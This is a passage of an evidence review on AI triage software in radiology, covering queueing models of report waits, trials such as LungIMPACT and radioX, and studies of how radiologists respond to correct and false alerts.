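| Sensitivity and specificity | Scans flagged | Flagged wait | Missed patient's wait | Diseased patients' mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 99% | 7% | 8.5 | 42 | 22 |
| 90% and 90% | 18% | 9.3 | 47 | 13 |
| 97% and 50% | 55% | 14 | 71 | 16 |

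The loosest setting detects the most disease, but patients with disease wait longer than they do at the middle setting because their scans are behind false alerts in the queue. If the software flagged every scan, or none, the mean wait would return to 40 minutes.

In *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA (2024) use a fuller version of this model, with several radiologists and with emergencies that interrupt all other work. They judge a triage device by how much it changes the mean wait of diseased patients. They assume a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 devices that the FDA has cleared. In the model, the device saves the most time in a busy department with few radiologists, and the share of emergencies makes little difference.

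The model assumes that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, which further shortens the wait for flagged scans. The paper reports a saving of about an hour for one radiologist at 80% load, but this can't be right, because patients in that setting wait only 40 minutes without the device. A plot in an earlier version, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), shows a saving of about 36 minutes for nearly the same settings, which agrees with the standard formulas for interrupted reading.

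### A test of the queue model on embolism scans

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) later checked the model against a real hospital in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They compared 4,694 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism from before the hospital introduced triage software with 6,558 from afterwards. For patients who had a clot, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

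| | Before | After | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The radiologists' workload explains the difference between the two rows. In working hours, a new scan of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes on average, and each reading took about 6.2 minutes. Three radiologists would therefore have been busy about 95% of the time, compared with 64% outside working hours. According to the model, adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would have reduced the saving to almost nothing.

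The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The hospital's records didn't show how many radiologists were on duty, and the department estimated three or four. The predictions in the table assume three, and with four the working-hours prediction would have been far too low. The researchers also had to discard 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. The period after the software was introduced included the pandemic, which may have changed the patients and the workload.

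Differences in load could still explain why other studies of embolism software disagree. Thompson and colleagues list three studies of scans for suspected embolism. Schmuelling and colleagues found a saving of 7 minutes that could easily be due to chance, Batra and colleagues found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and Rothenberg and colleagues found a non-significant drop from 52 to 44 minutes. Results for incidental clots vary even more. Topff and colleagues found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, but Savage and colleagues found no significant change. A scan done for another reason may sit in a queue for days, so flagging it can save far more time than flagging an emergency scan that someone is about to read anyway.

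### Moving a scan and sending a notice

The formulas also assume that the radiologist reads flagged scans first. Some software moves flagged scans up the worklist, while other software only sends a notification. Active reordering cut turnaround time by 43.7% and notification alone by 7.6%, according to a systematic review of 38 studies (Momin and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2025) cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

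Reordering could plausibly help more than notifications, since a radiologist has to notice a notification and decide to act on it. But the two percentages come from different studies in different hospitals, and a hospital with long queues has more to gain from either method. The difference between the percentages therefore doesn't show how much one hospital would gain by switching from notifications to reordering. Yi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the larger number, which their abstract describes as a reduction of "up to" 43.7% in some settings.

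### Turnaround time as a proxy

Hospitals tend to measure turnaround time because their computers record it for every scan, while a date of diagnosis may take months to arrive. But average turnaround can improve while the sickest patients wait longer. Suppose ten X-rays are waiting, of which nine are normal and take one minute each to report, and one shows a collapsed lung and takes five minutes. If the radiologist reads the collapsed lung first, its report is ready after 5 minutes and the average turnaround for all ten is 9.5 minutes. If the radiologist reads it last, the average falls to 5.9 minutes, but the report on the collapsed lung is ready only after 14 minutes. Rewarding software for average turnaround would therefore teach it to leave the cases that take longest to report until last.

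The meaning of the measure also depends on when the clock starts. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) report that mean turnaround for 1,054 chest X-rays at a Singapore hospital fell from 876 minutes to 82. They measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, and they warn against treating the result as a patient's waiting time. In the session with AI, eight radiologists re-read X-rays they had reported at least four weeks earlier, so no patient got an earlier result.

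Reordering can't have produced most of that drop. Turnaround fell by 94% for critical X-rays and 89% for normal ones, and moving some X-rays forward in the queue delays others. The radiologists also had a tool that drafted reports, and with it the median time to report a normal X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. A critical X-ray still took nearly 2 minutes, so a drafting tool strengthens the incentive to improve the average by reading normal X-rays first.

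Measuring turnaround only for diseased patients, as the FDA researchers do, removes that temptation, but it still gives a minute's delay the same weight for every disease. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* simulates a queue in which a model sorts X-rays by how likely they are to be abnormal. Mean turnaround for abnormal X-rays fell by 8% to 29%, depending on the dataset, but that average counts a delay in reading an old scar the same as a delay in reading a collapsed lung.

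Ranking patients by the harm that waiting would do them, as suggested earlier for triage software, avoids this. Let h be the expected harm to a patient from each extra minute of waiting, and s the time it takes to read the scan. If the radiologist reads patient 1 before patient 2, patient 2 waits an extra s₁ minutes, at a cost of h₂s₁. The opposite order costs h₁s₂. Patient 1 should therefore go first if

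h₁/s₁ > h₂/s₂.

The expected harm h is the probability of disease multiplied by the rate at which delay would do harm if the disease were present. Suppose one X-ray has a 5% chance of showing a condition that does 100 units of harm per hour of delay, and another has a 60% chance of showing one that does 1 unit per hour. The expected harms are 5 and 0.6 units per hour, so if both take equally long to read, the first X-ray should be read before the second, although it is much less likely to be abnormal.

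Only harm from delaying the report counts in h. If a patient's CT appointment is two weeks away regardless of when the report arrives, delaying the report by an hour does almost no harm, even if the disease is lung cancer.

### LungIMPACT

LungIMPACT tested whether earlier reports lead to earlier diagnoses. Woznitza and colleagues analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. At each of the five hospital trusts, they randomly assigned whole weekdays to prioritisation or to the usual order. The software, qXR, checked every X-ray for 29 types of finding and showed its marks in both groups, but it sent notices of suspected abnormalities to the worklist only on prioritisation days.

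The trial's main outcomes were the time to a CT scan and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. The table shows ratios of geometric means, which a few very long waits affect less than they affect ordinary averages. A ratio below 1 means that the scan or diagnosis came sooner with prioritisation.

| Time from X-ray to | Median without prioritisation | Median with prioritisation | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
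|---|---|---|---|
| Finished report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan, any reason | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if the report was coded to trigger one | 7 days | 6 days | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

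The median time to a CT scan is longer than the median time to a diagnosis because it includes scans unrelated to the X-ray. Of 13,347 CT scans, only 2,766 took place within 14 days, and when the researchers checked later scans by hand, they found none prompted by the X-ray. Among scans within 14 days, the median time to CT was 8 days in both groups.

The case for prioritisation depends on X-rays waiting long enough for their order to matter, the software flagging the patients with cancer, somebody reading those X-rays sooner, and an earlier report leading to an earlier CT scan. The trial supports most of this. X-rays waited a median of about two days, the software marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, and reports were ready about 13 hours sooner. However, the CT scans did not come measurably sooner.

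The most likely reason is a shortage of scans and appointments. Under the national standard, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across both groups, only 477 patients had one within 72 hours and 172 on the same day. Nationally, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025.

In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the report was normal, so prioritisation would only have brought false reassurance sooner. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the report found an abnormality. Arjun Nair, a radiologist on the trial, said in the statement from UCLH (2026) that these cases are "the ones that interest me most". Finding out which of them a CT scan could have caught might save more time than any change to the queue. The difference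 in waiting times may overstate the possible saving, because cancers that are hard to see on an X-ray may be slower to diagnose anyway, and the software may have marked something other than the tumour.

The result is less certain than Woznitza and colleagues' conclusion that prioritisation had no impact on the time to diagnosis. The confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly from eight days sooner to seven days later. If the whole 13-hour saving had reached the patients, they would have been diagnosed about half a day sooner, a difference far too small for the trial to detect. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-day difference, which could only happen if faster reports also sped up the later steps.

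Prioritisation may also have slightly increased the share of patients who had a CT scan within 14 days. The share was 3.4% (1,452 of 42,833) with prioritisation and 3.0% (1,314 of 44,112) without it, a difference of about four per 1,000 patients. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the trial had randomised individual patients, but it randomised days, and this wasn't one of its planned comparisons, so the result needs confirmation. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly between the groups.

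The trial covered only one product and one type of patient. A more accurate product probably wouldn't have changed the main result, since this one already flagged nine in ten of the cancers.

### Disagreements between the software and the report

LungIMPACT also produced an unusually large review of disagreements. The software and the report differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Experienced thoracic radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. The other 1,756 were left out because the researchers had limited the number of reviews for less serious findings.

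According to the paper's abstract, the review identified "actionable findings in 6,750 cases (23.9%)", but the table of review results lists only 4,994. The difference of 1,756 is the number of X-rays that nobody reviewed, so the abstract's figure appears to include all of them as actionable. The correct share is 4,994 of the 26,505 reviewed X-rays, or 18.8%.

Most of the actionable findings were not urgent. In 3,077 cases the reviewers recommended action by the family doctor, and in 1,283 they recommended a CT scan or referral to a cancer team. Not all of these 1,283 cases involved a finding that the radiologist had missed. For example, the software and the radiologist's report might both identify a tumour but differ on the size of the heart, and the reviewers would still recommend referral for the tumour. So a hospital can't use this figure to estimate how many more cancers it would detect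 with the software.

### Same-day scans in radioX

In radioX, a British trial that used no AI, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 (p = 0.03). Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions at a London hospital, covering 8,682 X-rays requested by family doctors. In half of the sessions, patients got an immediate report and, if the X-ray looked suspicious, the offer of a same-day CT scan. In the other half, the standard group, a radiographer reported the X-ray within 24 hours.

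In LungIMPACT, reporting was 13 hours faster and the median diagnosis came 2 days earlier, a difference that may be due to chance. In RadioX, reports in the standard group were already fast, with a median turnaround of about one hour, compared with zero in the immediate group. The median diagnosis in the immediate group came 31 days earlier.

The offer of a CT scan while the patient was still in the building is a much better explanation for the month's difference, since an hour's difference in reporting can't plausibly account for it. The offer removed the need to contact the patient, find a slot and arrange another visit. Fifteen of the 49 patients with lung cancer had a same-day scan.

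The small number of cancers is one reason to doubt the size of the effect. Another is that the slower patients in the two groups differed less than the medians suggest. Three quarters of patients had a diagnosis within 70 days in the immediate group and within 78 days in the standard group. A neighbouring hospital with standard reporting also had a median of 63 days, though with only 11 cancers. Even if radioX overstates the benefit, it shows that turnaround time is a poor guide to that benefit, since a manager who looked only at turnaround would have preferred the LungIMPACT intervention.

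Software could help provide such a service by choosing which patients should stay for an immediate reading. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that a flag should prompt immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of further tests. LungIMPACT didn't test this, and the existing studies can't separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the service. One hospital trust reported that the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI, but it had also extensively redesigned its pathway. In a Scottish evaluation, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray, but that service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the pathway.

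### Stroke, bleeding and other emergencies

Supporters of triage can reply that lung cancer is the wrong test because a tumour grows over months. A stroke destroys brain tissue within minutes, and a hospital that treats strokes keeps a team ready to act. If the team can start as soon as it hears about the scan, an earlier alert should lead to earlier treatment.

The evidence for stroke fits this argument. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues describe a study of software that detects a blocked large artery in the brain. With the software, the time from scan to notifying the treatment team was 22 minutes shorter than with standard care. The time from the patient's arrival to arterial puncture, the first step in removing the clot, was 23 minutes shorter. Earlier notification thus seems to have brought treatment forward by nearly the same amount.

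Minutes matter much more in stroke than in lung cancer. Thompson and colleagues convert waiting time into outcomes using a 2016 analysis by Saver and colleagues, in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9 more in every 100 with less disability. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, treating patients 23 minutes sooner would help about 6 in every 100. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate studies. The software study also compared patients with and without the software without randomising them, and a hospital may improve its stroke service in other ways when it installs new software. The result supports alerting the team more strongly than it supports reordering the queue, because a team that gets a direct message doesn't have to wait for a finished report.

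Flagging scans for an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain, does not always get them reported sooner. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (Bark, Basu and colleagues, 2024) examined software that flagged head CT scans for suspected bleeding in the worklist at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden. The software analysed scans from 2,306 patients, excluding stroke alarms, and 82% of its alerts were correct. But flagged scans were not reported significantly faster than unflagged ones in any category of urgency. For acute scans taken outside office hours, the median reporting time was 27.5 minutes with a flag and 28.4 minutes without one.

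Doctors at the hospital already prioritised urgent patients by marking each request as acute, subacute or routine, and neurosurgeons often looked at acute scans before the radiologist did. Only 17 flagged patients had their scans reported at least 30 minutes sooner than was typical for unflagged scans of the same urgency. All 17 had routine scans, and none needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care. Ten were being scanned to follow up a known diagnosis.

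A flag on a routine scan didn't guarantee prompt attention either. Nine flagged routine scans taken outside office hours waited a median of 1,422 minutes for a report, nearly a day. The study is limited because it compared flagged with unflagged scans rather than the hospital with and without the software. Only eight of the patients whose records the researchers reviewed had emergency surgery, so the study could have missed a rare patient for whom the flag made a large difference.

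Chendeb El Rai and colleagues also cite a hospital where software cut the median time to detecting a brain haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. The two results are compatible. A wait of more than eight hours suggests that the original reading order did little to put bleeding patients first, whereas in Uppsala acute scans were already reported within half an hour. Urgency labels are sometimes less reliable than they seem to have been in Uppsala. According to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, the information doctors give is often incomplete or ambiguous, and many hospitals still read scans in order of arrival.

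Evidence that triage software gets emergency patients through the hospital faster is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which report turnaround fell from 67 to 59 minutes and length of stay from 471 to 425 minutes. A report that arrives 8 minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes on its own, so something else probably changed as well. For suspected embolism, Schmuelling and colleagues found no significant effect on patients' time in the emergency department.

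Before buying triage software, a hospital can check its own records for how long patients with each urgent finding wait for a report under the existing priorities, and how long they then wait for the next test or treatment. Reordering the queue could help if the wait for a report is long and the next wait is short, as with an unsuspected haemorrhage on a routine scan. If the wait for a report is already short, the software can save little time. If patients wait much longer for the next step than for the report, as in LungIMPACT, the money would probably do more good spent on CT slots.

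## How radiologists respond to correct and false alerts

Once a flagged scan reaches the top of the queue, a radiologist still has to decide whether the software is right. That decision can go wrong in four ways.

| Response | What happens | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong alert | The radiologist accepts a false mark on a scan they would otherwise have called normal | Unnecessary tests or treatment |
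| Relaxing after a wrong all-clear | The software marks nothing, and the radiologist searches less carefully or dismisses a doubtful finding | Missed disease that the radiologist would have found alone |
| Alert fatigue | After many false alerts, the radiologist stops taking alerts seriously | Missed disease that the software found |
| Automation neglect | The radiologist gives the software's evidence less weight than its accuracy warrants, even on the first case | Missed disease that the software found, or tests on patients it correctly cleared |

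Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Radiologists may follow a wrong alert or become less careful after a wrong all-clear. Fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, lowering the alert threshold reduces wrong all-clears but produces more false alerts, which probably increases fatigue.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast radiologists in the United States have worked with alerts since the late 1990s, when clinics began to buy computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that introduced CAD during that time, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity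 rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found hardly changed (4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after). The fall in specificity amounts to about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms, as one would expect if radiologists followed false marks.

In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a larger comparison, of 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. The mammograms had been read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. CAD no longer increased false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss its marks, but it still brought no benefit. Among radiologists who had read both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer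 were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), possibly because they examined unmarked mammograms less carefully.

Neither study was randomised, and facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, partly blames the way radiologists read alongside CAD for the results. But neither study observed how they read, and the software was much weaker than today's.

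### Planted errors in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that planted wrong suggestions to see which radiologists would follow them. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from an RSNA press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

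| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are hard to convert into an estimate of harm to patients. The study compared readings made with correct and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings of the same mammograms, so some of the 12 mammograms may just have been difficult to read. A wrong category also doesn't always change a patient's care. For example, categories 1 and 2 both lead back to routine screening.

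In a Milan experiment reported in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Abbate, Penco and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%).

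Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI output, as the easiest way to avoid anchoring on its answer. The Milan figures suggest that this helps very little, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Adding a map of the image areas behind the recommendation roughly halved both rates, to about 17%, but the improvement may not carry over to real errors. If the map still reflected the software's original analysis, it would have conflicted with the planted advice, whereas the map for a real error would usually match the wrong advice.

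Experience seems to help, though the size of the benefit varies between studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Junior trainees chose the right management in 77% of cases with a sound estimate and 45% with a misleading one. Senior trainees did so in 91% and 89%. The misleading estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so a trainee who knew the subject could easily spot them, but a one-category shift on a real mammogram is much harder to notice.

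### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read the same 20 scans of brain arteries with and without commercial software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. They chose ten scans on which the software had marked a harmless spot and ten on which it had marked only true aneurysms. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and in each session every radiologist read some scans with the software and some without. The table shows each result without the software, then with it. The second and third columns count readings of the harmless spots, out of 30 per group.

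| Readers (three in each group) | Spot rated certainly normal | Follow-up MRI advised | Aneurysms found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

The software helped the trainees find every aneurysm, but its false marks also misled them. Their 30 readings of a false mark led to 12 additional MRI recommendations, or 0.4 per reading, while the neuroradiologists made no additional recommendations because of false marks. The trainees' specificity fell, though this could be due to chance. Recommendations for catheter angiography, a more invasive test, did not rise in any group. Average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

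Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an alert for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Teaching radiologists about automation bias would not change that, because they already doubt the alert.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The clearest evidence on how readers respond when AI misses a cancer comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers in the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 cancer-free mammograms with false marks, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not mislead them.

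When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers fixated on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the software. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. They may have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them.

The order of the sessions could also explain the result. Everyone used the software in the second session, and readers who had become more reluctant to recall women by then would have shown lower sensitivity and higher specificity even without it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing aided and unaided readings in both sessions.

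According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to prioritise avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because the median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. A vendor would need a more accurate model to follow both pieces of advice, because lowering an existing model's threshold to catch more cancers also adds marks.

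### Too little weight on the model's evidence

Other radiologists make too little use of the software. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without contextual information that the AI lacked. The experiment included 227 radiologists, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. The contextual information improved performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of their own reading.

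Both mistakes can be described with odds. A radiologist who has looked at an X-ray should revise the odds of disease as follows:

new odds = own odds × L^w, with w = 1.

Here L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the AI gives this output for diseased patients than for healthy ones, among patients who look the same to the radiologist. Automation neglect means using a w below 1. Assuming independence means using the L for all patients, which is too large if the AI is reacting to the same shadow the radiologist has already seen.

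Suppose a radiologist puts the risk of disease at 20% (odds of 1/4), and the AI's output has an L of 16 for patients in general. If the output reflects something the radiologist hasn't seen, the odds should rise to 4, a risk of 80%. If it mostly reflects the same shadow the radiologist saw, L might be only 2 among patients who look alike to the radiologist, and the risk should be 33%. A radiologist who assumes independence and sets w at 0.5 multiplies the odds by 4 either way, giving a risk of 50%. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so underweighting the output doesn't cancel out the mistake of assuming independence.

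Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either a human or the AI than to a human assisted by AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

This result is compatible with the planted-error experiments, because a radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it deserves will still move towards a wrong suggestion, as would an ideal reader. In the example with new information, the right response is to raise the estimated risk to 80%, and one in five such patients will turn out to be healthy. Radiologists who use good advice will therefore follow it in some cases where it is wrong, and this becomes a problem if they are less accurate overall than they would be without the software.

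Evidence of neglect in practice comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm screening trial in which AI software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. DOTmed, a trade publication, reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' warning that this behaviour may hide some of the software's benefit.

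### False alerts in a US teleradiology service

The US Department of Veterans Affairs' national teleradiology service, whose radiologists read emergency scans remotely, uses software to detect bleeding in the brain. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) evaluated this software on 61,704 consecutive head CT scans. Because only 2.7% of patients had a bleed, only 21.1% of the alerts were true, even though specificity was 92.1%. Sensitivity was 75.6%, towards the lower end of the 68% to 99.7% range reported for commercial products of this kind in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025).

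| Scans on which the radiologist found no bleed | Number | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s |
| With the software, no alert | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| With the software, false alert | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |

A scan with a false alert took 62 seconds longer to read than one without an alert. Over the 14 months of the study, this added up to about 77 hours, or almost four minutes for each of the 1,192 true alerts. Scans without an alert took 13 seconds longer to read than scans did before the software was introduced. If the software caused this increase, it added another 189 hours, more than twice as much as the false alerts did. Other changes between the two periods could also explain the increase.

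The 62-second figure probably overstates the effect of an alert. According to the study's data sheet, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, false alerts were associated with calcifications, image artefacts and changes after surgery, which can make a scan slower to read even without software. The radiologist's report was also the reference standard, so if the software found a bleed that the radiologist dismissed, the study counted the alert as false.

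*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a later survey of 65 of the service's radiologists about the software. False alerts were acceptably rare for 18.5% of them, while 34% said the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits. Half trusted the software when it agreed with them, and 3.1% (two people) trusted it when it disagreed. About a third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and 31% said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess themselves. Only 29% recommended keeping it.

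Only a third of the radiologists agreed that the software identified most bleeds, although in the earlier study it had flagged three quarters of the bleeds that radiologists reported. Frequent false alerts may have given it a worse reputation than it deserved. The radiologists still spent longer on falsely flagged scans than on unflagged ones, so the alerts seem to have annoyed them without making them ignore the alerts, as alert fatigue would.

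### From experiments to everyday reading

Software is wrong much less often in everyday use than in these experiments. In the test by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In the British eye-tracking study, two thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, and the software had missed a third of those cancers. Frequent errors could make readers more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiments may understate automation bias. But readers may take less care when no patient depends on the answer. Those in the British study also had little experience with AI (Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*), so they may not have known when to distrust it.

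Even if the loss of sensitivity is as large in practice, it applies only to cancers that the software fails to mark. If 8 in 1,000 women at screening have a cancer and the software misses one in ten of those cancers, 0.8 per 1,000 go unmarked. A fall of 32 percentage points in readers' sensitivity for the unmarked cancers would then lead them to miss about 0.26 more per 1,000 women. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI-supported reading raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 in the MASAI trial. That gain of 1.4 is net of any cancers missed because radiologists relaxed. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies and can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

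Self-reports aren't a reliable measure of whether radiologists look less carefully after an all-clear, because people may not notice when they do. In the teleradiology survey, 6.2% said they did.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 389 radiologists at an American health system who read 117,063 scans for suspected lung clots before and after the system began using the software. The radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's alerts in the first year of use and 12% by the second. Alert fatigue would have raised the rate, but these alerts were much more credible than those in the teleradiology service, since radiologists agreed with 84% of them overall. Individuals also varied widely, and some still rejected half of the alerts after years of use.

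The radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. If the software flagged a steady 10.7% of scans, accepting 18 percentage points more of its alerts would have added about two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The diagnosis rate did not clearly change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could have hidden an increase of that size. Independent experts would have to review the disagreements, as they did in LungIMPACT, to settle the question.

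Several studies found that radiologists and pathology experts did better with AI. RSNA describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and detected cancer more accurately with AI. Pesapane mentions a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 7% of cases.

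Studies in shadow mode, where radiologists don't see the software's results, show only how much radiologists could gain. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that software at Northwell Health in New York found 55 brain aneurysms that radiologists had not reported in 3,856 scans, an increase of 39%. To achieve the full gain, radiologists would have had to accept all 55 correct alerts, and 22% of the software's alerts were false.

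### The cost of a false alert

The net-benefit formula counts every true alert as a gain and a missed case as no worse than having no software. Radiologists' reactions change both assumptions. Measured in cases of disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the net gain is

T × m × a − M × d − F × k.

T is the number of true alerts. Of these, m is the share that point to disease the radiologist would have missed, and a is the share of those that the radiologist accepts. M is the number of diseased patients without an alert, and d is how much less often the radiologist finds their disease because of the missing alert. F is the number of false alerts, and k is the harm of one false alert relative to the benefit of one extra case found.

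Software as accurate as the teleradiology service's would raise about 20.4 true alerts and 77 false alerts per 1,000 scans, and miss about 6.6 bleeds. If radiologists would miss a tenth of the bleeds by themselves and accept half of the alerts for those bleeds, the software adds 20.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about one detected bleed per 1,000 scans. If radiologists stay as careful as before on scans without an alert, the software is worth using as long as a false alert does less than 1/75 as much harm as finding one more bleed does good. If they become less careful and their detection of the bleeds the software misses falls by 10 percentage points, the limit drops to about 1/210. If it falls by about 15 points, the gain is gone even if false alerts do no harm.

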